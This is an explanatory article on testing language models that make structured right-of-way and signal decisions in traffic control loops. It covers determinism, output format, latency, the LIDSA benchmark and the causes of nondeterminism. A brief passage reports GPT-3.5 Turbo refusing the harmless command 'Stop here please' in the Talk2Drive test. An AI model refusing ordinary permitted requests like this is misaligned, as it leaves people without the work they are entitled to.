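# Testing language models for safety-critical structured decisions: determinism, output format and response time

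## How a language model gives advice inside a control loop

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece by its probability given everything before it. Engineers have begun to put language models inside control loops, in which software measures a physical or technical system, decides what to do, acts, and measures again. The model's role in the loop is to return a structured decision, which is a choice from a fixed set of actions in a format that a program reads. The choice is called an advisory if other software or a person carries it out.

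Even a sensible advisory can be useless if the software cannot read it, if it comes too late, or if the same question gets a different answer the next time.

### One cycle at an intersection

In *LIDSA*, Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah (2026) simulated a four-way intersection with no traffic lights. Every vehicle drives itself and announces its route by radio, and a language model decides which goes first. Suppose an ambulance is coming from the north, 150 metres from the stop line, and a car from the east, 120 metres out, both going straight on. A second car is coming from the south, opposite the ambulance and not in its way. The western approach is empty.

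Sensors and radio messages supply the state, which is the description of the controlled system that the model gets for each decision. In LIDSA, the state has one entry for the leading vehicle on each approach, including its intended manoeuvre, its priority class and the pressure of the queue behind it. The prompt therefore never holds more than four entries, however long the queues get.

Software then writes the state into a prompt, the text that goes to the model. How the prompt describes the state matters a great deal. In *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran models on simulated intersections with traffic lights. At one intersection they tried two descriptions of the traffic, a raw list of lanes and a version that grouped queues and waits by the green light that would serve them. With one model, the average waiting time was 296.7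 seconds under the raw list and 3.65 seconds under the grouped version.

The prompt asks for the answer in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. In simplified form, a good answer for these three vehicles would be:

`{"north": "CLEAR", "east": "YIELD", "south": "CLEAR"}`

CLEAR means go, and YIELD means let the other approach pass first. A third role, SHARE, lets two equally jammed approaches move at once at reduced speed. A parser, a small program that turns text into data, reads the model's answer and checks it against a schema, which lists the required fields and the values each may take. An answer with `"east": "WAIT"` is valid JSON but fails the schema because WAIT is not one of the roles.

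A fixed program handles the remaining steps. CLEAR means the speed limit, 13.89 metres per second or 50 km/h. At that speed the ambulance reaches the stop line in 10.8 seconds and, allowing one more second to cross, leaves the junction after 11.8 seconds. The eastern car should take at least that long to cover its 120 metres, so the program sets its speed to 120 / 11.8 = 10.2 metres per second, about 37 km/h. The car then arrives just as the ambulance leaves. If the result had been below 3 metres per second, the program would have stopped the car instead.

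The program repeats this arithmetic every second. This is its control period, the time from one round of measuring and acting to the next. LIDSA queries the model in the background about every 30 seconds and keeps applying the latest roles in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues used a control period of 5 seconds and asked the model for a new decision in each one.

A deadline is the latest time an answer can arrive and still be used, and a fallback is the preset action that runs if no usable answer has arrived by then. Lakas and colleagues think that an answer more than 5 seconds old may leave too little time for a change of speed to matter. Their program stops waiting after 30 seconds and then sets every approach within 200 metres to CLEAR. This surprising fallback tells everyone to go and leaves collision avoidance to a separate watchdog program, which slows the later of two conflicting vehicles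 to 2 metres per second. The fallback never ran in their simulations. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) describes a more conventional arrangement for ordinary signals. If the model's output fails the schema, the system discards it and uses the action that a smaller forecasting network had already proposed.

In simulations with medium traffic, the average vehicle lost 22.2 seconds at the intersection with LIDSA, compared with 72.9 with the best competing controller and 203.7 with fixed-cycle lights. Near saturation, the average loss with LIDSA was 261.7 seconds, only slightly below the best competitor's 264.1.

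### How the model arrives at a role

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks a token. Suppose the answer so far ends at `"east":` and the probabilities are 0.70 for YIELD, 0.25 for CLEAR and 0.05 for SHARE, treating each role as a single token. If the software draws at random according to these probabilities, one answer in four will be CLEAR, which sends the car across the ambulance's path.

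Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these odds. At temperature T the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At T = 0.5, the chance of YIELD rises to about 88% and the chance of CLEAR falls to 11%. Greedy decoding, which is what "temperature 0" conventionally means, always takes the most probable token, so the car gets YIELD. If the model had given CLEAR a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding would have picked CLEAR instead. Greedy decoding also doesn't guarantee identical answers, because the probabilities can shift slightly between runs.

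Some models no longer let callers set the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature a caller sends, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. A test plan that requires setting the temperature to 0 won't work on either model.

Callers increasingly get control instead over reasoning mode, also called "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate working before its answer. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists six levels of effort for that model family, from none to max. At the intersection, a model in this mode might write several paragraphs on whether the southern car conflicts with the ambulance before it starts the JSON. Those paragraphs may improve the answer, but the vehicles keep moving while the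 model writes them.

The model runs on an inference server, a machine that usually answers requests from many customers at once. A request from the intersection crosses a network, may wait in a queue, and shares processors with other requests. Latency, the time from a stated starting event to receipt of the answer, includes all of these delays. Anthropic measures it from when the caller submits the prompt. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026), which studies software that must approve an action before it runs, measures from observation to action instead. It then converts that time into control periods, rounding up, so 2 seconds in a loop with a period of 0.25 seconds is 8 periods during which the system has kept changing. This measure suits a control loop better because it shows how old the observation is when the system acts on it. Providers also advertise time to first token,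 which is useful for a chatbot whose user starts reading at once but of little use to a parser that must wait for the closing brace.

A newer kind of service, called a "typed decision model", returns a choice instead of text. The caller supplies a list of options, and the service returns one of them along with a probability for each option. Zhang and colleagues tested two of these services, TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. In the traffic-signal test, the two services' median response times were between 0.28 and 0.68 seconds, compared with 0.88 to 1.77 seconds for four small chat models.

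### Advice to a person, advice to a program, direct control

A decision is safety-critical if making it badly, late or not at all can contribute to death, injury or serious damage. Deciding right of way for an ambulance is one example. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) order the uses of language models in cars by how safety-critical they are, from voice recognition for entertainment, through hazard analysis before the car is on the road and live explanation of its driving, to control of the vehicle.

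As the model gets more direct control of the vehicle, the most important factor is what stands between its answer and the wheels. A person who reads "the ambulance first, the eastern car waits" can act on it without any JSON and can notice when the advice is absurd, but people are slow and get used to agreeing. A program needs the right field and the exact word, but it applies its checks every time, as LIDSA's watchdog does once a second. Under direct control, nothing in between can refuse or soften the answer. Talk2Drive, an open-source project that Feakins and colleagues examined, comes close to this. The driver speaks, a speech recogniser transcribes the words, the model selects a script, and the script moves the car.

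*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging model advice in industrial plants, distinguishes three levels of authority. An advisory system may only explain, recommend checks and suggest escalation. A supervised one may propose corrective actions for a human to approve. A constrained autonomous one may propose actions within preset limits. Authority can shrink during an incident, for instance when a sensor becomes unreliable, but model output requesting more authority is never grounds for granting it. LIDSA sits near the top of this scheme because no human approves its outputs, even though they are called "speed advisories".

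### Four ways a cycle can fail

The first problem is that a model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose two ordinary cars approach from the north and the east, at the same distance and with equal priority, so either may go first. The model gives the northern car CLEAR. A network fault makes the program send the identical request again, and this time the model gives that car YIELD. Both answers are readable, prompt and acceptable, but the northern car has to brake after being told to go, and an engineer who replays the logged state after a near miss may never see the answer that caused it. This model lacks run-to-run determinism. A deterministic model can still be wrong, for example by making the ambulance yield in ten runs out of ten.

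Feakins and colleagues ran four models in Talk2Drive on 30 spoken commands each and found an answer that the software could not read. GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" with "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request", when the software needed the name of a script. The model was the fastest of the four, and none of its runs took longer than 4.6 seconds from end to end, so speed was not a problem. A correct answer can also be unreadable. If a model gave the correct roles in a friendly English sentence, LIDSA's parser could not read them either.

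In the same test, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a reasoning model, took 17.5 seconds on average and 103 seconds at worst. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.4 kilometres in 103 seconds. Yet the slow model didn't choose worse than the others. It agreed with a simple keyword rule on 19 of 30 commands, second only to GPT-5.2 with 21, though Feakins and colleagues used the rule only for comparison and don't treat it as the truth. An answer can also meet its deadline and still be stale, meaning that it was acceptable for the observed state but is no longer acceptable when applied. Shraga and colleagues built their study around this case, which can occur without an attacker or malfunction because the system keeps changing before the answer arrives.

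An answer can arrive quickly and in the right format and still be wrong. One Talk2Drive command was "Slow down and move to the right lane." In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, the speech recogniser returned an empty string, and the model selected a change to the left lane. The speech recogniser failed first, but the model still output a valid command in the wrong direction. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a typed service, picks from a list the caller supplies, and its median response took under 0.7 seconds. On a network of three intersections, it still produced an average waiting time of 62.8 seconds, with wide variation between runs, compared with 6.2 seconds for lights on a fixed timetable.

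One wrong answer could also affect many cars, because LIDSA stores each set of roles and reuses it when a similar conflict comes up. In a simulated hour at medium traffic, it called the model about 19 times and served some 1,584 further requests from storage, or roughly 85 for every call.

None of the four faults implies another, but they can share a cause. For example, long reasoning delays the answer and may also reach the token limit, which cuts the JSON off partway. Multiplying the four separately measured rates as if they were independent may therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the combined risk.

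General benchmarks measure wrong answers and mostly don't test for the other three faults. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, reports the share of correct answers, so a model can score 90% twice while missing different questions each time. Scoring requires only a letter, which can be extracted from surrounding text, and response time isn't measured. HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, tests format a little more, because code that doesn't run fails. But running as Python is a different requirement from fitting a schema with three permitted words. A common way of scoring HumanEval also gives credit if any one of several attempts passes, so variation between attempts can raise the score. Lakas and colleagues found no existing benchmark that tested consistency, format and latency together under the conditions of an intersection, so they wrote their own.

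## A published test of five models as right-of-way arbiters

Lakas and colleagues set three requirements for a model acting as LIDSA's arbiter. "Logical determinism" means consistent roles for conflict states with the same structure. "Structured-output reliability" means JSON that the parser can read without fallback handling. "Real-time latency" means an answer within 5 seconds.

### The rules

The model gives each occupied approach a role (CLEAR, YIELD or SHARE), which applies to the vehicle at the front. Ordinary software gives the vehicles behind a fourth role, FOLLOW, and times them to arrive three seconds after their leader. Two approaches conflict if their leaders' paths through the junction overlap. Lakas and colleagues wrote down how to resolve conflicts, in a fixed order:

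1. An approach with an emergency vehicle gets CLEAR. Every approach in conflict with it gets YIELD, and the rest get CLEAR.
2. If two conflicting approaches are both jammed, and about equally so, both get SHARE.
3. In any other conflict, one approach gets CLEAR and the other YIELD. Priority class decides, so a bus beats a private car. If the classes are equal, weighted waiting time decides, and after that queue pressure.

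Queue pressure is the number of queued vehicles multiplied by their average delay, where the delay includes a penalty for crawling so that a slow queue doesn't pass for a moving one. SHARE applies when both pressures exceed a threshold and the difference between them is below a tolerance. The program then sets the speed for approach a, in conflict with approach b, as

v_a = 0.85 × V_max × P_a / (P_a + P_b)

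where P is the pressure and V_max is the speed limit. Suppose eight cars on one approach have stood for 20 seconds on average, and seven cars on the other for 22 seconds. Leaving out the crawling penalty, the pressures are 160 and 154, and the leaders get 6.0 and 5.8 metres per second, a little over 20 km/h each. Both are now heading for the same 12-metre box at the same time. Keeping them apart is up to the watchdog.

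### The benchmark and its results

The benchmark has 20 scenarios. Six test whether the model applies clear rules correctly, four test tie-breaking by waiting time and pressure, four test congestion and the SHARE role, and four test output format. The remaining two come under "operational fitness", and one of them tests determinism. The determinism scenario ran ten times and the other nineteen ran three times each, for a total of 67 calls per model.

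Lakas and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. They set the temperature to 0, asked for JSON and switched off thinking in the models that had it. Switching off thinking was probably sensible, because when Zhang and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of four newer chat models at one simulated intersection, each model produced its shortest waiting times at the lowest setting.

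| Model | Logic accuracy | JSON parse rate | Role safety | Mean latency | 95th-percentile latency | Calls over 5 s (of 67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 1.59 s | 2.61 s | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 1.91 s | 2.54 s | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 2.63 s | 4.24 s | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 2.98 s | 4.52 s | 2 |
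| Kimi K2 | 91.9% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 5.18 s | 6.90 s | 22 |

The 95th-percentile latency is the time within which 95% of the calls finished. The benchmark's description does not define role safety, but the name suggests the share of answers that do not give CLEAR to two conflicting approaches.

Four of the models differ so little except in speed that their ranking depends on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came first, at 93.3%, on a composite score that gives latency the largest weight, and Lakas and colleagues chose it for their traffic simulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly more accurate and had a slightly lower 95th-percentile latency, but two of its calls took more than 5 seconds. With only 67 calls per model, differences this small are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

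Kimi K2 was late on a third of its calls. Its parse rate of 95.0% doesn't match any whole number of calls out of 67 (63 would be 94.0% and 64 would be 95.5%). Nineteen scenarios out of twenty would be exactly 95.0%, so the rate is probably an average over scenarios, with Kimi K2 losing the equivalent of one whole scenario to unreadable answers. If an unreadable answer also scores zero for logic, most of its shortfall in accuracy is a format problem, and about 97% of its readable answers were right.

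These models are no longer current. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a successor to one of them, on traffic-light decisions in November 2026. Its 95th-percentile latency was between 1.6 and 2.4 seconds, depending on the road network. The two studies used different prompts, so comparing their results doesn't reliably measure progress, but a ranking that depends on latency goes out of date quickly.

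### The missing result

Determinism is the first requirement listed and has its own scenario, with ten calls to each model. But the results table has no figure for it, the discussion of the table doesn't mention it, and the composite score doesn't include it.

Logic accuracy gives a hint of what happened. If it is also an average over scenarios, one completely wrong answer among the ten repeats would lower a model's score by half a percentage point, so Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 99.8%, can't have given one, while Claude Haiku 4.5, at 98.8%, could have given two. This inference holds only if the repeated scenario had a single correct answer. In a tie, such as two ordinary cars at equal distances, a model could have alternated between the cars without lowering its score.

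The test is also narrower than the requirement. The requirement covers states with the same structure, such as a conflict between north and east and the same conflict rotated by 90 degrees. Sending one scenario ten times checks only whether identical input gets an identical answer. A model could give the same answer all ten times and still favour whichever approach the prompt lists first.

### An hour of simulated traffic

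For the second half of the study, Lakas and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in charge of a junction in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Each approach had a single lane. They simulated an hour of traffic at three levels of demand, with three random seeds for each, and ran four other controllers on the same traffic:

- Fixed-cycle lights give each road 30 seconds of green in a 68-second cycle.
- SCATS, an adaptive signal controller, switches between three preset timing plans as traffic grows.
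- AIM, short for Autonomous Intersection Management, uses no lights. A vehicle within 60 metres of the junction asks for a reservation and gets the earliest slot that is free of conflicts.
- GLOSA, short for Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory, gives each vehicle a speed that brings it to the junction during the green phase of an imaginary fixed cycle.

The main measure is control delay, the time a vehicle loses compared with driving the whole route at the speed limit.

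| Mean delay per vehicle | Fixed-cycle | SCATS | AIM | GLOSA | LIDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand | 25.1 s | 24.1 s | 15.1 s | 23.8 s | 10.5 s |
| Medium demand | 203.7 s | 199.2 s | 87.2 s | 72.9 s | 22.2 s |
| High demand | 360.4 s | 344.7 s | 287.0 s | 264.1 s | 261.7 s |

LIDSA did best at medium demand, where it cut delay by 89% compared with fixed-cycle lights and by 70% compared with GLOSA. Lakas and colleagues explain that arbitration matters most at this level because there is enough traffic for bad decisions to start a queue, but not so much that a queue is inevitable.

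The fixed-cycle figure is somewhat suspect, though. By the study's capacity formula, 30 seconds of green in every 68 lets about 794 vehicles an hour through from each approach, and the busiest approaches had 500. An average delay of more than three minutes is too long for lights running at 63% of capacity. Perhaps vehicles turning left had to wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and blocked the only lane. The 89% improvement is measured against lights that were failing at a load they should have handled.

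Lakas and colleagues also grade the controllers from A to F by the delay thresholds of the *Highway Capacity Manual*, an American engineering reference. At medium demand, they give every controller except LIDSA an F. GLOSA should have got an E, because its delay falls within the 55 to 80 seconds set for that grade in the manual's thresholds for traffic lights, which the Texas Department of Transportation reproduces in *10.3.4.4 Results and Measure of Effectiveness (MOEs)*. GLOSA would get an F on the stricter scale for stop signs, but on that scale the fixed-cycle lights would get a D at low demand, and the study gives them a C.

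At high demand, LIDSA's lead over GLOSA shrinks to 2.4 seconds, or less than 1%. Lakas and colleagues report only that the standard deviation between seeds was below 5% of the mean for their main measures. Since 5% would be 13 seconds here, the two controllers may well be equally good. GLOSA also got slightly more vehicles through (1,806 against 1,794) and had a shorter average queue, while LIDSA had a shorter peak queue.

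This level of demand looks well past saturation, though the study calls it near saturation. The stated flows add up to about 2,820 vehicles in the hour, and at most 1,806 of them completed their trips under any controller. The average delay covers only completed trips, so it leaves out the thousand or more vehicles still on the road or waiting to enter it.

Emergency vehicles and buses did less well than the rules would suggest. Lakas and colleagues set a maximum delay near the junction for each class. At medium demand, LIDSA kept 51% of these vehicles within that limit, compared with 15.7% for the next best controller. At high demand, it kept 8.3% within the limit, about the same as GLOSA. The emergency rule can clear an approach, but on a single lane an ambulance still has to wait for the cars in front of it.

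The study does not measure collisions or watchdog interventions. This is a serious omission because the system sometimes sends two conflicting streams into the junction together, and the results don't show how often the watchdog had to intervene after a bad assignment.

### What a short program could have done

All three precedence rules compare a few numbers and categories, so a programmer could write them as ordinary code in an afternoon. The program would answer in well under a millisecond, produce valid output every time and always assign the same roles for the same state. It would also get full marks for logic wherever the benchmark's correct answers follow from the rules, so a model could match it on those scenarios but not beat it.

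The written rules leave some gaps. The emergency formula allows for only one emergency approach, so it doesn't settle which of two ambulances on crossing paths goes first. The rules also don't cover cases where every tie-breaker is equal, or where an approach wins one conflict and loses another. A programmer would have to decide each case, but that takes a few more lines of code, and engineers could inspect the decisions before any car relied on them.

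Rule-based controllers can also give priority to emergency vehicles. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposed the reservation scheme behind the AIM baseline and included an extension that prioritizes emergency vehicles with little added delay for other traffic. Lakas and colleagues describe the version of AIM in the LIDSA study as simply assigning the earliest free slot.

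An experiment to isolate the model's contribution would replace the model with the rule program and leave the rest of LIDSA unchanged. None of the four baselines does this, and each differs from LIDSA in several ways at once. AIM, for example, controls a vehicle only in the last 60 metres, while LIDSA applies its roles from 200 metres out, which gives it over three times the distance to smooth a vehicle's approach. LIDSA's advantage could come from that distance, the SHARE role or the speed arithmetic rather than from the model. At low demand, the program called the model only 13 times in the hour.

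Lakas and colleagues argue that rule-based approaches work poorly in complex, changing traffic, and that a model can weigh conflicts, priorities, queues and smooth driving together without a separate rule for each. This argument isn't convincing for the system they built, because they wrote a precedence order that covers every objective except energy use. The model receives each vehicle's preference for smooth driving, but if that preference changed a role that the written order had already determined, the benchmark should count the change as an error. They acknowledge that they refined the prompts by trial and never tested how much the answers depend on the wording.

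The argument is stronger when a controller has a goal but no rule that defines the right answer. Zhang and colleagues asked their models to choose the green light that would minimise total waiting. For a fair comparison, they included Greedy-queue, a baseline that reads the same traffic summary as the models and gives green to the longest queue. They also included MaxPressure, an established rule that compares the queues before the junction with those beyond it. The table shows mean waiting times in seconds, with the range across all six language models, including the two typed services.

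| Road network | MaxPressure | Greedy-queue | Six language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synthetic intersection | 6.00 | 6.03 | 3.32 to 4.37 |
| One intersection from a real map | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.45 to 1.21 |
| Four intersections in a grid | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.77 |
| Three intersections from a real map | 0.98 | 53.55 | 0.98 to 62.83 |

On the synthetic intersection, every model beat both rules, so the models were doing something better than counting cars. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the shortest waits there, but it let through fewer vehicles than Greedy-queue, 351 an hour compared with 401. On the other three networks, some models matched or narrowly beat the better rule and others did worse. On the last network, two models had average waits of more than half a minute.

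*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review of the wider field, similarly finds support for using such models to interpret incidents, explain decisions and query traffic data, but none for the claim that they control traffic better than specialised methods. It recommends optimisation, max-pressure control and multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which controllers learn by trial and error, as baselines. The LIDSA study does not compare its system with any of these.

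A language model may be more useful when something happens that the rules don't cover. In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei and Yang (2026) kept a max-pressure controller running the lights and added a language model above it to handle unforeseen incidents. In heavy traffic, the delay in their ambulance scenario was 97.6 seconds with the controller alone. Adding DeepSeek-V3 reduced it to 5.2 seconds the first time the system encountered the incident and to zero the second time. Adding GPT-4o reduced it to 71.0 seconds the first time and 6.3 seconds the second. These gains are large, but ambulances are foreseeable, and a simple priority rule might have achieved much of the same improvement.

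## Whether the same input gives the same output

Run-to-run determinism means that the same input gives the same output every time. "Output" can mean any of three things that a model call produces in turn: a probability for every possible next token, the text generated from those probabilities, and the decision that the parser reads from the text. A test can compare any of these, and two runs may match on one but differ on another.

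### Probabilities, text and decisions

Suppose the intersection program sends the state with the ambulance twice, and YIELD has a probability of 0.700 for the eastern car in one run and 0.698 in the other. Greedy decoding writes YIELD both times, so the texts match despite the different probabilities. In another pair of runs, the answers might differ only in spacing, with `"east": "YIELD"` in one and `"east":"YIELD"` in the other. The parser ignores the space, so the decisions are still the same, and the cars behave identically in all four runs.

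Two runs can match at one level and still differ at the next. If the software samples with fresh random numbers, identical probabilities can produce YIELD in one run and CLEAR in another. Identical texts can lead to different actions if one misses the deadline or if an engineer changes the parser between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, lists parsing, retries and timeouts as a source of variation separate from the model.

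At an intersection, the same input must always produce the same decision, but the model's probabilities don't have to be identical each time. They are still worth recording because they show how close the model was to the opposite decision.

### Sampling and rounding

The most obvious cause of variation is sampling. Sampling uses random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A caller can make sampling repeatable by fixing the seed, or avoid it with greedy decoding.

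Neither measure deals with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with three significant digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which is stored as 1,250.

Each addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 10.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 from left to right gives 10.0, because each step gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0. If the numbers are added in pairs, the first pair gives 10.0 after rounding and the second gives 0.08. Their sum is 10.08, which rounds to 10.1. The exact total is 10.12.

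A language model computes its scores from very long sums, on a graphics processor (GPU) that does many additions at once, and the order of addition can change the result. That order is fixed for any given piece of work, but it depends on how much other work the GPU has. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a popular explanation for varying answers, that the GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of addition, is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same bits every time.

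### How other people's requests change the answer

GPUs are efficient only when they process many requests together, so an inference server groups waiting requests into a batch. A kernel, a program for one GPU operation such as multiplying matrices, divides its work according to the batch size.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With one request in the batch, the kernel splits the numbers between two processors to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both processors can stay busy handling whole requests, so the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d. These two orders can give 10.1 and 10.0, as in the example above.

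A kernel F has batch invariance if a request gets the same result in every batch and at every position. In symbols, if request i of batch X is identical to request j of batch X′, then

F(X)_i = F(X′)_j

down to the last bit, whatever the sizes of the two batches. Most kernels in ordinary use lack this property. The server as a whole may still be deterministic, because the same set of requests would give the same set of answers. But each caller controls only one request in the set, and the traffic from everyone else keeps changing. Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason why nearly all language model services give varying answers at temperature zero.

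Setting the temperature to zero can't remove variation caused by rounding, because the rounding happens while the model's scores are being computed, and temperature only affects how the software uses those scores to choose the next token.

In the earlier example of two evenly matched cars from the north and the east, the software is about to pick the northern car's role. Suppose the score for CLEAR is the sum of 10.0, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, and the score for YIELD is the sum of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 10.0, both added in the order listed, keeping three significant digits at each step.

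| | Exact sum | Request alone: (a + b) + (c + d) | Batch of four: ((a + b) + c) + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for CLEAR | 10.12 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Score for YIELD | 10.06 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Role under greedy decoding | CLEAR | CLEAR | YIELD |

For the same input, the northern car goes first if the server is quiet and waits if it is busy. A gap of 0.1 between two scores corresponds to probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the two options were almost equally likely. The change also affects the rest of the answer, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. If the northern car gets YIELD, the eastern car will probably get CLEAR.

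### How often this happens

Real models keep more digits in their running sums than this example does, but they compute a very large number of sums per token. Even so, for most tokens the rounding differences are too small to change which one is chosen. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) measured the gap between the two highest token scores at each position. The median gap was between 4 and 19, which makes the top token at least 50 times as likely as the runner-up. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions and below 0.001 at roughly one in 10,000.

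Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, counted the tokens that changed when five open-weight models ran with greedy decoding at different batch sizes. They compared each output with a deterministic reference and stopped comparing once the two texts had diverged. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed, depending on the model and the task. In four of the five models, the alternative token was always among the three highest-scoring ones.

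These rates add up in long answers. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of flipping, a 1,000-token answer would change somewhere 99% of the time, and a 25-token answer 12% of the time. For a short JSON answer, 12% is probably an overestimate, because the schema largely determines the brackets and field names, leaving only the roles open. Reasoning mode loses this advantage. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a small early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

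In its best-known experiment, Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

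Queens is part of New York City, so a program that only needed the city would have reached the same result from either output. At the intersection, however, switching between CLEAR and YIELD would change the decision.

### Why middling probabilities move most

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities changed when the same input was run repeatedly. They ran four open-weight models on four types of GPU, with each test question in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and repeated each configuration 50 times. About 90% of the probabilities changed by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% changed by as much as 5%. The large changes were in probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The pattern was similar across models and GPUs, and the changes grew with batch size.

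The explanation is in the formula that turns scores into probabilities, which is called softmax. With scores z,

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Fu and colleagues found that rounding disturbed the scores by similar amounts at every level of probability. But when there are two main candidates, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes each candidate's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. For δ = 0.1, that is 2.5 percentage points at p = 0.5 and 0.1 percentage points at p = 0.99.

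A choice with a probability in this range won't necessarily flip. If YIELD has 0.70 and CLEAR 0.25, the gap between their scores is about 1.03, so a shift of 0.1 doesn't change the greedy choice. Under sampling, the same shift might raise the chance of CLEAR from 25% to 27%. At an intersection, that would add little to the existing one-in-four chance of the wrong role, though Fu and colleagues think such shifts can substantially affect sampled text.

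They also suggest, more usefully, that a single run can show how easily an answer could change. A role with a probability of 0.99 is very unlikely to flip, while one with 0.52 may well do so. Some typed decision services return a probability for each option with every answer.

### Remedies and what they cost

Batch-invariant kernels always add numbers in the same order, even when another order would be faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source inference server, adopted them from Thinking Machines Lab. In the lab's test, one GPU took 26 seconds to write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with ordinary kernels. With batch-invariant kernels it took 55 seconds, or 42 after some optimisation.

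Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured SGLang's deterministic mode on a small Llama model. When they processed thousands of requests in bulk, the mode produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. With 12 requests arriving each second, the median response time more than doubled, from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. That is close to the 5 seconds that LIDSA allows, though the answers were much longer than a set of roles. The mode also slows requests that don't need repeatable answers if they share a batch with one that does. With one such request among 11 in progress, total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

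Gond and colleagues built LLM-42 to avoid this. It relies on a weaker property than batch invariance: most kernels add in the same order whenever the batch has the same size, whoever else is in it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The server writes a few dozen tokens the ordinary way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It feeds those tokens back through the model in one pass of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
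3. It compares the tokens from the two passes. If they all match, it releases them to the caller.
4. If they don't, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next one from the checking pass, discards the rest and carries on from there.

More than half of the requests needed no correction. Callers choose the check for each request, so it could be turned on for an intersection's requests and left off for other customers on the server. In the test where one of 11 requests used the check, the server produced 911 tokens per second, within 3% of normal speed. A set of roles is short enough to check in one pass.

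MarginGate, built by Chu and colleagues, reduces the checking further by checking a token only if the two highest scores are close. On one Llama model, it checked 18.56% of tokens and still gave identical answers every time. On a model trained for reasoning, it had to check 49.5%.

CoRun, the system from Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt separately, then generates all answers in batches padded with dummy requests to a fixed size of 256. In one measurement, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. The padding is wasteful when few requests are active. With a single request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the padded size exceeded 64, so it is better suited to bulk processing than to handling requests from a single intersection.

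It isn't clear which system is faster when every request needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than batch-invariant kernels in all but one of their workloads, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both those kernels and CoRun. The two teams used different models, and each team's results favored its own system. Zhao and colleagues also found that LLM-42 discarded 45% of its tokens on a mixture-of-experts model, compared with 24% on an ordinary model of similar size. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, and they suggest that rounding can change which parts it uses.

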